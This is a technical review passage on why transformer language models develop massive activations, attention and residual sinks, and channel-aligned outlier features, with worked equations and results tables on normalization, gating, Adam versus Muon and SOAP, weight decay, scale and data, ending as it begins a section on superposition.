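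They also fed random noise to Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the trained model still produced values above 1,000, which is how a bias should behave. They conclude that the root cause is mostly independent of the data, though the data may amplify outliers further. The test shows that a trained model can produce outliers without real text as input, but it can't rule out the training data as a cause, because the model had already been trained on text.

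Adding 1 to the softmax denominator lets the attention weights sum to less than one, so a head can output almost nothing without a sink. Vemula cites work by Kaul and colleagues in which this change removed the attention sinks but left the massive activations. Idle heads therefore can't be the only reason for large values.

### Rescaling through normalization

A residual sink is large at most tokens, so it can't single out one of them for a head to attend to. Qiu and colleagues propose outlier-driven rescaling as an explanation for both attention sinks and residual sinks. An extreme attention score dominates the softmax denominator and shrinks all the other weights, and an extreme channel likewise shrinks the other channels by dominating the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by.

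Take a vector with 4,095 channels of size 1 and one channel of size 1,000. Its root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}095 + 1{,}000^2}{4{,}096}} \approx 15.7,$$

so after RMSNorm, with all gains at 1, the ordinary channels shrink to about 0.064. Without the outlier they would have stayed at 1. Raising the outlier to 2,000 would shrink them to about 0.032. The network can thus set the strength of 4,095 channels by changing a single one.

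After RMSNorm normalizes the activations, the outlier is about 64, which would swamp the other channels if the gain, a learned multiplier for each channel, didn't then shrink it. Qiu's group found this suppression in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. The gain for channel 304, the residual sink, fell as low as 0.004 in one layer, while most other gains stayed near 1. A gain of 0.004 would reduce the 64 in the example to about 0.26.

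Their general result is an upper limit on the size of the output. Let $r$ be the outlier's share of the vector's length, $|h_d|/\lVert h\rVert$, let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest gain, and let the outlier's own gain be at most $\epsilon\lambda_{\max}$. Then

$$\mathrm{rms}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \lambda_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, the limit falls as the outlier grows. In the example, $r$ is about 0.998, and with $\epsilon = 0.004$ the limit is about 0.064.

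If the network uses outliers for rescaling, it should be possible to move them from the activations into the weights. Qiu's group tested this with PreAffine, which adds a learned multiplier for each channel just before RMSNorm. In a 2-billion-parameter model that already had gated attention, the peak activation fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. The multiplier was now doing the rescaling, reaching 7.19 in one channel where the gain after normalization was only 0.06.

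GatedNorm instead places a gate after RMSNorm. For the normalized vector $y$ it computes

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each entry to between 0 and 1, swish is another name for SiLU, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The two matrices pass through only about 16 dimensions, so the gate is cheap. It reduced the peak further, to 430, and the loss to 1.951. In the larger model no gain fell below 0.73, so the network no longer had a channel that it needed to suppress after normalization.

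Using one gate for the whole vector reduced residual sinks about as well, but the loss stayed close to the baseline. This version is a fairer test of the hypothesis about what residual sinks do, because an outlier also rescales all the other channels by a common factor, and the result supports that hypothesis. It also suggests that GatedNorm's lower loss comes from adjusting channels individually, which outliers cannot do. Qiu's group did not investigate why a network would need to rescale its inputs.

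### Large activations and gradients

The size of massive activations is puzzling. Once a few channels dominate a token's vector, normalization means that making them ten times larger hardly changes what the next block receives. Yihong Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for an explanation in training, where gradients do depend on the vector's size before normalization.

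In a head's forward pass, token $i$ takes in the value $v_j$ with weight $a_{ij}$. In the backward pass the gradient returns along the same path with the same weight:

$$\nabla_{v_j} L = \sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}\,\nabla_{o_i} L,$$

where $o_i$ is the head's weighted average at token $i$. If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.5 and their gradients agree, the sink's value vector receives 500 times the gradient of one token. If the gradients are unrelated and equally large, they partly cancel, and the total is about 16 times that of one token.

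Yihong Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. They compared the gradient at the first token with the gradient at the next 31 tokens, measuring both at the normalized input to attention. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, in their own models and in public ones such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, since that token can only attend to itself.

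The gradient passes through RMSNorm before it returns to the residual stream, and RMSNorm multiplies its length by at most $\gamma_{\max}/\mathrm{rms}(h)$, where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest gain. For the vector with one channel at 1,000, this factor is again about 0.064. A large activation therefore damps the gradient at the tokens where the gradient accumulates. In the measurements, tokens with larger norms showed stronger damping, and the gradient in the residual stream changed little in size across an attention block.

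If large activations develop in response to this gradient pressure, relieving it by other means should make them shrink. The researchers tested this with V-scale, which replaces each value vector $v$ by

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v,$$

with a learned constant $C$ for each head. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. When $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a hundredth of $C$, only 1% to 3% of the gradient gets through, and when it is a hundred times $C$, the gradient is almost unchanged.

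In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. The first token's activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. Because V-scale also shortens the value vectors, the researchers ran a control that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, and activations still shrank. At 1 billion parameters, V-scale barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 22.83 with it and 22.84 without it.

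The control run is strong evidence that gradients at sink tokens affect how large activations become, but weaker evidence of how they do so. Training lowers the loss, and the loss doesn't directly reward smaller gradients, so the damping effect alone does not explain why the weights move towards larger activations. The control run covered only the 300-million-parameter size, and Yihong Chen and colleagues note that they can't exclude other influences, such as the data or the optimizer.

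### Training models that cannot use outliers

Qiu's group tested the rescaling hypothesis by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Each model had a different modification that either hindered outliers or substituted for them.

| Variant | Learning rate | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax attention and RMSNorm) | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
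| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Dynamic Tanh and gated attention | 0.0020 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated attention and a gate after each tanh | 0.0020 | 53 | 1.969 |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipping at 100 or at 10 | 0.0043 | Training diverged | Training diverged |
| Gated attention and clipping at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |

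Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with the function $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$, applied to each channel separately, so one channel can no longer affect the scale of the others. The outliers almost disappeared, but the loss rose by 0.252, which raises perplexity by about 29%. Adding gates removed nearly all of that increase. These results are the best evidence in the table for rescaling, although some of the loss gap may come from slower learning. Plain Dynamic Tanh diverged at every learning rate tested except the lowest, so it trained at roughly a ninth of the baseline's rate.

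Clipping caps every activation in the residual stream at a fixed limit and leaves normalization in place. The baseline diverged with a limit of 100, but its loss rose by only 0.006 with a limit of 1,000. With gated attention, even a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. So most of the instability seems to come from disrupting attention, while limiting residual sinks slightly raises the loss on its own. That increase is hard to judge because the table gives a single loss per configuration, and differences of a few thousandths could be chance.

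Gating also helped in larger models. Qiu's group trained a 24.6-billion-parameter model with gated attention on 500 billion tokens. Adding GatedNorm raised its average score over 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. More than a third of that gain came from one mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7.

### The dispute over necessity

Qiu and colleagues concluded that outlier-driven rescaling is essential for training transformers. Shangwen Sun's group reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that massive activations and attention sinks are by-products of the standard design and that either can be removed without harming the model. The group separated the two phenomena in experiments at 7 billion parameters.

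| Variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

An extra RMSNorm on each block's output prevents any single block from adding a huge value to the residual stream. With this change, the massive activations shrank or vanished, and perplexity did not get worse. The attention sinks remained, so they don't require massive activations.

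The last row shows the reverse, with far fewer sinks and activations ten times larger. Shangwen Sun's group infers that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when predicting from nearby words. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model's training loss excluded such early positions, so the drop in sinks may partly reflect unfamiliar inputs.

Much of the disagreement with Qiu's group comes from limited precision. A perplexity of 10.1, reported to one decimal place, can't reveal a difference in loss much smaller than 0.01, and clipping at 1,000 raised the loss of Qiu's model by only 0.006. The results for Dynamic Tanh conflict more seriously. A loss increase of 0.252 would have raised a perplexity of 10.1 to about 13, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues measured 10.0. Their base learning rate was 0.0003, slightly below the only rate at which Dynamic Tanh trained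 stably for Qiu's group. Rescaling through normalization may mainly allow training at high learning rates. Model size and data also differed, so testing this would require running both designs over the same range of rates.

Liang and colleagues also challenge the idea that models need large values. They add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the fourth power of each activation divided by about 3, so it hardly affects ordinary values but becomes very large for outliers. In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the penalty reduced the peak activation from 823 to 17 and improved perplexity from 20.04 to 18.68. Qiu's ungated baseline diverged when activations were clipped at 100, so the method of suppression evidently matters. A value above a clipping limit passes back no gradient, whereas a penalty keeps pushing the weights towards smaller outputs.

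Even so, a low peak doesn't show that rescaling has stopped, because RMSNorm's output depends only on the ratios between channels. Dividing the earlier example by 50 gives 4,095 channels of size 0.02 and one of size 20, and RMSNorm still returns 0.064 and 64. A model can therefore keep all its activations at or below 20 and rescale exactly as before. Liang's group would have to report how large the outliers are relative to the other channels to rule that out.

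Vemula approached the question by redesigning the residual stream. If outliers arise because one stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer, separating these roles should remove the outliers. His models have a working stream, which each block can partly erase, and an answer stream, which blocks can only add to. By the end of training, the output depends on the answer stream alone.

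The outliers reappeared in the answer stream, whose largest channel averaged 7.0 times the median channel in a model with 290 million parameters, compared with 28.3 times in a standard transformer. That channel was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, a concentration absent from the standard model. A stronger penalty on adding to the answer stream raised the first-token ratio to 4.7. Vemula takes the outlier's return as evidence that it has a function.

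A simpler explanation is that the outlier could have formed in the working stream, which still feeds ordinary attention through RMSNorm, and then been copied into the answer stream. The answer stream accumulates copies of the working stream, passed through a learned map that starts out as the identity, and the largest channel was number 22 in both. Vemula also trained each configuration only once, and his 290-million-parameter models had a perplexity of about 56, worse than the 41 of his smaller ones. The experiment counts against the version of the by-product hypothesis in which the stream's double role causes outliers, but it does not test the version in which softmax and normalization cause them.

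Results on gating bring the two main positions closer together. Qiu's group and Shangwen Sun's group both found that gates which respond to the input reduce attention sinks and massive activations without hurting performance, and Shangwen Sun's group describes sinks as a learned substitute for such gates. A transformer seems to need some way to control how much each head contributes. Sinks and large activations provide it in the standard design, but a gate can do so instead. On this reading, Qiu's group is right that the outliers' function matters, and Shangwen Sun's group is right that the outliers themselves are replaceable. Vemula also cites a proof that softmax attention cannot perform certain tasks without sinks, which fits this view as long as the proof does not extend to gated designs.

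Gating accounts well for the outliers tied to attention, but the cause of residual sinks is still open. With gated attention, activations peaked at 2,800 in Qiu's 2-billion-parameter model but at only about 200 in Shangwen Sun's 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu's model had trained at 14 times the learning rate. Qwen3-Next, which also has gated attention, still has a residual sink even though its activations are small. GatedNorm reduces residual sinks further, but only Qiu's group has tested it so far.

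## How the optimizer, model size and training data affect outlier features

Attention sinks, rescaling and gradient damping may explain why a transformer develops a large value in its residual stream, but not why that value sits on a single channel. The network could compute the same function with the value spread over many channels, so something in training must concentrate it on one.

### Tracing the cause to Adam

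Elhage and colleagues looked for that cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a test batch of 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 channels in a typical layer had values above 6 at least once.

The researchers tested whether LayerNorm causes outlier features, since it subtracts the mean over channels and gives each channel its own gain. They replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that has one learned multiplier for the whole vector and therefore treats all directions alike. The model performed just as well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

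Rounding was another possible cause. Adding a small number to a large one loses the small number's last digits, so keeping large features in their own channels might help. To test this, the researchers rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in the trained model with the modified normalization. The test loss, about 3.02, rose slightly on average, but by much less than it varies between random seeds, so the trained model evidently doesn't rely on having large features in their own channels.

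Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two models with built-in rotations. In the first, every block applied the same random rotation to what it read from the stream and reversed it when writing back, so the blocks and the stream used different axes. In the second, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the original, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. With the shared rotation, however, heavy tails reappeared on the axes inside the blocks, about as strong as in the original model. With independent rotations, only weak tails remained, mostly in early layers.

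The outliers thus follow the axes on which the network stores its weights, and they become strong only when many layers share those axes. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, so it acts on the same axes. Elhage and colleagues tentatively concluded that Adam was the likely cause, but some unidentified mechanism could also act on these axes.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a synthetic set of simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only for a very small model. The result is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment with channels in this model.

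### How scaling each weight can favour a channel

Rotating the residual stream does not affect training with SGD, but it does with Adam, which can favour directions aligned with individual channels. For example, suppose two weights each write to a different channel, and at every step the loss gradient has a steady component of 0.01 in one direction and random noise of +1 or −1 in the perpendicular direction. If the steady component falls entirely on the first channel, Adam's running averages for the first weight are $m = 0.01$ and $\sqrt v = 0.01$, so the weight moves by the full step size $\alpha$. The second weight receives only noise, which averages out, so it barely moves.

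If both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each weight receives a steady gradient of about 0.007 and noise of about 0.707, so $m/\sqrt v$ is about 0.01. Together, the two weights move by $0.01\sqrt{2}\,\alpha \approx 0.014\alpha$ in the steady direction. The same signal therefore moves the weights about 70 times faster when it is alone in a channel. With SGD, the weights would move by $0.01\alpha$ in both cases.

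Features that lie along a channel could thus outgrow features that mix channels. It is uncertain whether this happens in real networks, and Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanics within Adam as an open question. The example explains why features align with channels, but not why one channel should become hundreds of times larger than the others.

He and colleagues offer a partial answer for size. They split the change in kurtosis at each step into powers of the learning rate $\eta$ and found that the terms beyond the first power drive most of the growth. For instance, when a channel changes from $x$ to $x+\eta\delta$, its square changes by

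$$2\eta x\delta + \eta^2\delta^2.$$

Halving the learning rate $\eta$ and doubling the number of steps leaves the total from the first term roughly the same but halves the total from the second. This fits their experiments, in which lower learning rates produced weaker outliers. In one case, reducing the maximum rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 weakened the outliers without slowing training.

### Architecture matters too

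He et al. tested whether Adam is sufficient on its own to produce outliers in any architecture by keeping AdamW and changing the normalization. In models with about 130 million parameters, kurtosis became large with LayerNorm, with RMSNorm and, most of all, with a version of RMSNorm that has no learned gains. The paper describes a rise of over four orders of magnitude, although with 768 channels its measure can only range from 1 to 768. Moving the normalization to the post-norm position did not prevent the outliers either.

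Removing normalization reduced outlier features. The Outlier Protected block drops the normalization before the attention and feed-forward sublayers and instead multiplies each sublayer's output by a factor below 1, which limits the growth of the running sum. It also usually normalizes the queries and keys, which stops attention from collapsing onto single tokens. At 1.2 billion parameters, this model and a standard pre-norm model both reached a perplexity of 13.9. At 7 billion parameters and 6 billion training tokens, the standard model's average kurtosis exceeded 600, while the protected model's stayed below 10 with about the same loss. Both models used AdamW, so Adam alone does not produce extreme outliers.

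He and colleagues connect outliers to how similar the vectors for different inputs are. Let $X$ hold the vectors for $n$ inputs in $d$ channels, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. With kurtosis in their pooled version, the following identity holds:

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{j\ne k}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{jk}^2 = \sum_{a,b}\big(XX^{\top}\big)_{ab}^2.$$

The right side adds up the squared dot products between inputs, and rotating the channels doesn't change it. The left side splits the same total between kurtosis and the overlap between pairs of channels. If every input produces the same vector, the right side is $n^2d^2$. If that vector lies along one channel, the kurtosis is $d$ and the overlap term is zero. If it has equal size in every channel, the kurtosis is 1 and the overlap term makes up nearly the whole total.

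Very similar inputs therefore make extreme outliers possible but not inevitable. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, kurtosis in the layer with the worst outliers peaked above 1,000, at about the same time as the average similarity between that layer's inputs peaked above 0.8. The link between similarity and outliers also depended on whether the optimizer scaled each weight separately. This suggests that the architecture makes inputs similar and Adam concentrates their shared part in a few channels.

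The identity also limits what we can conclude from the experiments with SGD and built-in rotations. The low kurtosis in these experiments shows that no channel dominates, but the stream could still have one very large direction that mixes many channels. In that case the optimizer would determine how the large value is distributed across channels, not whether it exists.

### Changing the optimizer without giving up speed

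SGD trains most language models too slowly, so He and colleagues also tried SOAP, an optimizer that rotates the weights' coordinates to axes estimated from the gradients, applies AdamW there and rotates the result back. SOAP still scales each coordinate separately, but along the rotated axes instead of the network's own channels. It greatly reduced outliers in pre-norm models without learned gains, and so did a rotated version of AdaFactor, another optimizer that normally scales weights one by one. The choice of optimizer also affected outliers in a plain feed-forward network that they trained to classify images. SGD and Adam converged at similar speeds, but SGD produced weaker outliers.

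A gentler change is to raise Adam's constant $\epsilon$, which reduces the boost Adam gives to weights with small gradients. For a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, the update is about 99% of a full step with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but only about 9% with an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$.

The table shows results for 125-million-parameter models trained without dropout at a maximum learning rate of 0.001. Kurtosis is the pooled version, which has a minimum of 1. "8-bit" means that the researchers rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits after training.

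| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
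| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW, larger $\epsilon$ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP lowered kurtosis by a factor of ten or more in the pre-norm and Outlier Protected models and also improved perplexity, so fast training doesn't require outliers. With gated attention the reduction was less than twofold, and the paper doesn't explain why. The larger $\epsilon$ helped at this size, but at 7 billion parameters it brought kurtosis below 10 only by slowing convergence significantly.

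The table also shows that kurtosis is an imperfect guide to rounding damage. In the pre-norm model, the larger $\epsilon$ lowered kurtosis but more than tripled the 8-bit perplexity, although the perplexity varied widely between repeats (standard deviation 87.5).

### A trillion tokens without outliers

The largest test of this approach comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They replaced Adam with Muon, which treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix $G$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each. Muon sets all the strengths to 1:

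$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\mapsto\; UV^{\top}.$$

If we rotate the stream by a matrix $R$, $G$ becomes $RU\Sigma V^{\top}$ and the step becomes $RUV^{\top}$, which is the original step rotated by $R$. Muon therefore favours no channel, like SGD, but it ran at 97.9% of Adam's training speed.

The separate gain for each channel and the embedding tables at the network's input and output could still favour individual channels. The researchers replaced the separate gains with a single gain for the whole vector. They kept Adam for the embedding tables because Muon would have slowed training by a further 6%, but they added a learned matrix next to each table so that large values there could spread over many channels. After training, one can merge these matrices into the tables.

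To separate the effects, they trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The last column gives the perplexity after simple rounding of the weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits.

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | 4-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
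| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, extra matrices | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single gain | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings lowered kurtosis by only 13%. Replacing it in the embeddings as well lowered kurtosis by 80%, so Adam's effect on the embedding tables alone seems enough to sustain strong outliers throughout the network. Kurtosis with Muon throughout was still 361, far from zero, so there must be another source. This is most likely the separate gains, since using a single gain made the largest difference of any individual change.

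These runs do not show how much of the improvement comes from the optimizer, because Park and colleagues never trained a model with Adam and both architectural changes, the single gain and the extra matrices. Elhage and colleagues' 200-million-parameter model had a single gain and still developed heavy tails under Adam, so the single gain alone is probably not enough to prevent them. Whether adding the extra matrices would prevent them is unknown.

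The full recipe also kept kurtosis low throughout a much longer run of one trillion tokens. After rounding to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a same-sized model trained with Adam on the same number of tokens.

Most of the Adam model's rounding problem comes from the alignment of its outliers with channels, which a rotation after training can largely undo. With simple 4-bit rounding, the model's perplexity was above 14,000. With QuaRot, which rotates activations to spread large values over many channels, it was 16.62, not far from the 14.38 of the model trained without outliers.

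The outlier-free model still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, the sink heads had large query and key values in a few channels, while in the outlier-free model these values were spread over many. This is consistent with the optimizer affecting how a network implements a function more than whether it has one. However, Park and colleagues tested only one model size and did not compare Muon with other optimizers such as SOAP.

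### Random seeds and weight decay

Adam gives channels an advantage over other directions but applies the same rule to every channel, so chance should decide which channels become outliers. McClendon and colleagues confirmed this by comparing models that differed only in their random seed. In their 51-million-parameter model, channel 207 was the largest with one seed and channel 263 was the largest with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m had no channel in common among their top three. The number of large channels, the layer where they first appeared and the token that carried them also varied.

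The outlier channels settle early in training. In the 51-million-parameter model, the top channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. In Pythia-410m, the final top three channels were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that, in models trained with 4-bit numbers, large values also drifted between channels during the first several thousand steps and later stayed in a small fixed set.

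Weight decay then affects how large the activations become. McClendon and colleagues took a checkpoint near the peak and continued training with and without weight decay. The median channel kept growing without it, but with it the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. This is a causal test for the typical channel, but the massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate and did not clearly decline.

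They also trained models with different decay coefficients $\lambda$. The massive activation peaked earlier with stronger decay, and without decay it did not peak during the run. The peak's height was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling $\lambda$ approximately halved it.

To explain the exponent, they considered the weights $w$ that write to the largest channel and assumed that the channel's size is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$. AdamW changes these weights by $-\eta(\tilde g+\lambda w)$ at each step, where $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam's scaling. Ignoring terms in $\eta^2$ gives

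$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx -2\eta\big(\langle w,\tilde g\rangle+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\big).$$

$\lVert w\rVert$ stops growing when $-\langle w,\tilde g\rangle = \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. If the push along $w$ weakens in proportion to $1/\lVert w\rVert$, then $-\langle w,\tilde g\rangle$ is a constant $c$, and $\lVert w\rVert$ peaks at $\sqrt{c/\lambda}$. The researchers chose the $1/\lVert w\rVert$ form to match the measured peaks, so the match is not evidence for it. But the same form implies that $\lVert w\rVert$ should grow with the square root of time before decay becomes important, and they measured such growth.

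The same exponent could also arise if Adam's updates moved $w$ in random directions. In that case, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ would grow by about $\eta^2\lVert\tilde g\rVert^2$ per step through the term that the model omits. Balancing that growth against decay again makes $\lVert w\rVert$ proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so we can't conclude from the exponent alone that the loss favours large channels.

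Direct measurements in Pythia provide better evidence. The raw gradient's push along $w$, as a fraction of $\lVert w\rVert$, was only about $10^{-4}$, compared with a decay coefficient of $10^{-2}$. After Adam's scaling, the push exceeded the decay coefficient for the large channels and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam seems to keep the large channels from decaying by amplifying their small but steady gradients. However, the scaled pushes were similar for channels that later collapsed and channels that survived, so this doesn't explain which outliers last.

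Shrinking weights alone do not explain the later decline either. At the standard $\lambda$ of 0.1, $\lVert w\rVert$ rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the channel declined, because the activation produced per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

More weight decay could lower the peak in one architecture but help create outliers in another. Dong and colleagues cite work showing that, over long training, weight decay aligns SwiGLU's gate and up weights, which turns the block into a quadratic amplifier. They observed the alignment increasing steadily but did not vary weight decay to test whether it was the cause.

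### The apparent threshold at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues found that outliers seemed to become systematic at around 6.7 billion parameters, with large values in the same few channels throughout the network. This made outliers look like a consequence of size and gave reason to expect problems in every larger model.

Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, disputed this. McClendon and colleagues summarize their finding as showing that outliers are sensitive to pretraining conditions and are not an inherent product of size. Experiments by He and colleagues support this both below and above the supposed size threshold. In a pre-norm model with 125 million parameters and default settings, 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4. At 7 billion parameters, the Outlier Protected model had almost no outliers.

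However, Elhage and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier if it exceeded 6 at any of about 131,000 tokens in one layer, whereas the 2022 definition requires the same channel to be large across many layers and tokens. A small model can easily meet the first definition without meeting the second. Dettmers and colleagues also used a different 8-bit method from He and colleagues. The results from smaller models therefore do not disprove a rise in systematic outliers near 6.7 billion parameters, but they do show that a small model can have outliers strong enough to spoil 8-bit rounding.

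In more recent models, size only weakly predicts the largest activation. In measurements by Chen and colleagues, the peak rises with size within Qwen2.5, from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 22,144 at 32 billion. But Gemma-3-4b-it reaches 245,760, about seven times the peak of Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters. Model families differ in architecture, data and training recipe, so the comparison does not show which of these matters.

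The effects of model size and training length are also easy to confuse. McClendon and colleagues found that the ratio of the largest channel to the median increased with size in Pythia. But the gap between the leading channels and the rest also widened within a single model, Pythia-410m, from a factor of about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end. To test fairly for a size threshold, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same architecture and optimizer, and compare them both after equal numbers of tokens and at equal loss. The existing evidence supports a tendency for outliers to strengthen with size under some training recipes, but not a fixed threshold.

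### What the training data contribute

Puccetti and colleagues hypothesized in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) that outliers arise from token frequency in the training data. Liang and colleagues list token frequency among the main explanations that trace outliers to data. The hypothesis is plausible because a frequent token appears in nearly every batch and can supply the small, steady gradients that Adam amplifies. It also fits the massive activations at full stops and words such as "and" and "of", which are among the most common tokens in English text.

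Token frequency explains spikes at the first position less well, because almost any token can produce one there, including many that must be uncommon. Some rare characters are exceptions, which suggests that a token needs a minimum amount of training to produce a spike. Beyond that minimum, position seems to matter more than frequency.

Liang and colleagues reject data as the root cause of the outliers. They also ran the reverse of their random-noise test, feeding real text to the same architecture with random weights, and no activation reached 10. Together, the tests show that the outliers come from the trained weights, but the training text could still have shaped those weights.

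Language models evidently do not need large or diverse data to develop outlier features. Caples and Neuhaus measured an excess kurtosis above 100 after training only on synthetic children's stories. He and colleagues found outliers in models trained on code, on books, on a mixture of books and Wikipedia, and on filtered web pages, and their conclusions about architecture and optimizer held across these datasets. Data could still affect how strong the outliers become, and He and colleagues suspect that the prediction task contributes to them. The inputs to the final output layer had similar kurtosis with and without normalization, which suggests that some of the structure there helps the model make predictions.

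The amount of training has a visible effect. Chen and colleagues measured four checkpoints of Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model, during its training:

| Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7,648 |
| 10 trillion | 9,024 |
| 15 trillion | 9,600 |
| 20 trillion | 10,240 |

The peak rose by about a third while the number of tokens quadrupled. But later checkpoints had also gone through more optimizer steps, which could strengthen the outliers even if the model kept training on the same text.

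Gu and colleagues (2025) studied data more directly in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. According to McClendon and colleagues, the study covered how data distribution, optimization, the loss and architecture affect whether attention sinks appear during pretraining. But an effect of data on sinks would not establish an effect on outlier features, because Park and colleagues' model had sinks without outliers.

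None of the outlier experiments described here varied the diversity of the training data while holding the number of steps fixed. Such a test would train the same model, with the same optimizer, learning rates and number of tokens, on text from one narrow source and on text from many sources, and repeat each run with several seeds. It would compare the strength of the outliers rather than their channels, which change with the seed. Without such a test, the language-model evidence offers little direct support for the proposal that diverse data cause outliers in CLIP.

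## What superposition is and why small networks develop it

The standard explanation of superposition is based on the data, while explanations of outlier features mostly concern the architecture and the optimizer. If each input contains only a few of the many things worth representing, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions, and the overlaps between their representations will rarely do harm. Most of the theory comes from networks small enough to check by hand.

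In the superposition literature, a "feature" is a concept with a numerical value, such as how striped a shirt is, whereas in "outlier feature" the word means a channel.

### A definition with two conditions

Suppose an input has $n$ features with values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a layer with $d$ channels stores them as a weighted sum of vectors,

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i = Wx,$$

where $w_i$, the $i$-th column of $W$, points in the direction of feature $i$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues with two conditions. First, the direction of every feature in the set must overlap with that of at least one other, so that $w_i \cdot w_j \ne 0$. Second, a single decoder, meaning a function that turns $h$ into estimates $\hat x_i$, must recover every feature in the set to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

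$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\hat x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)} \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

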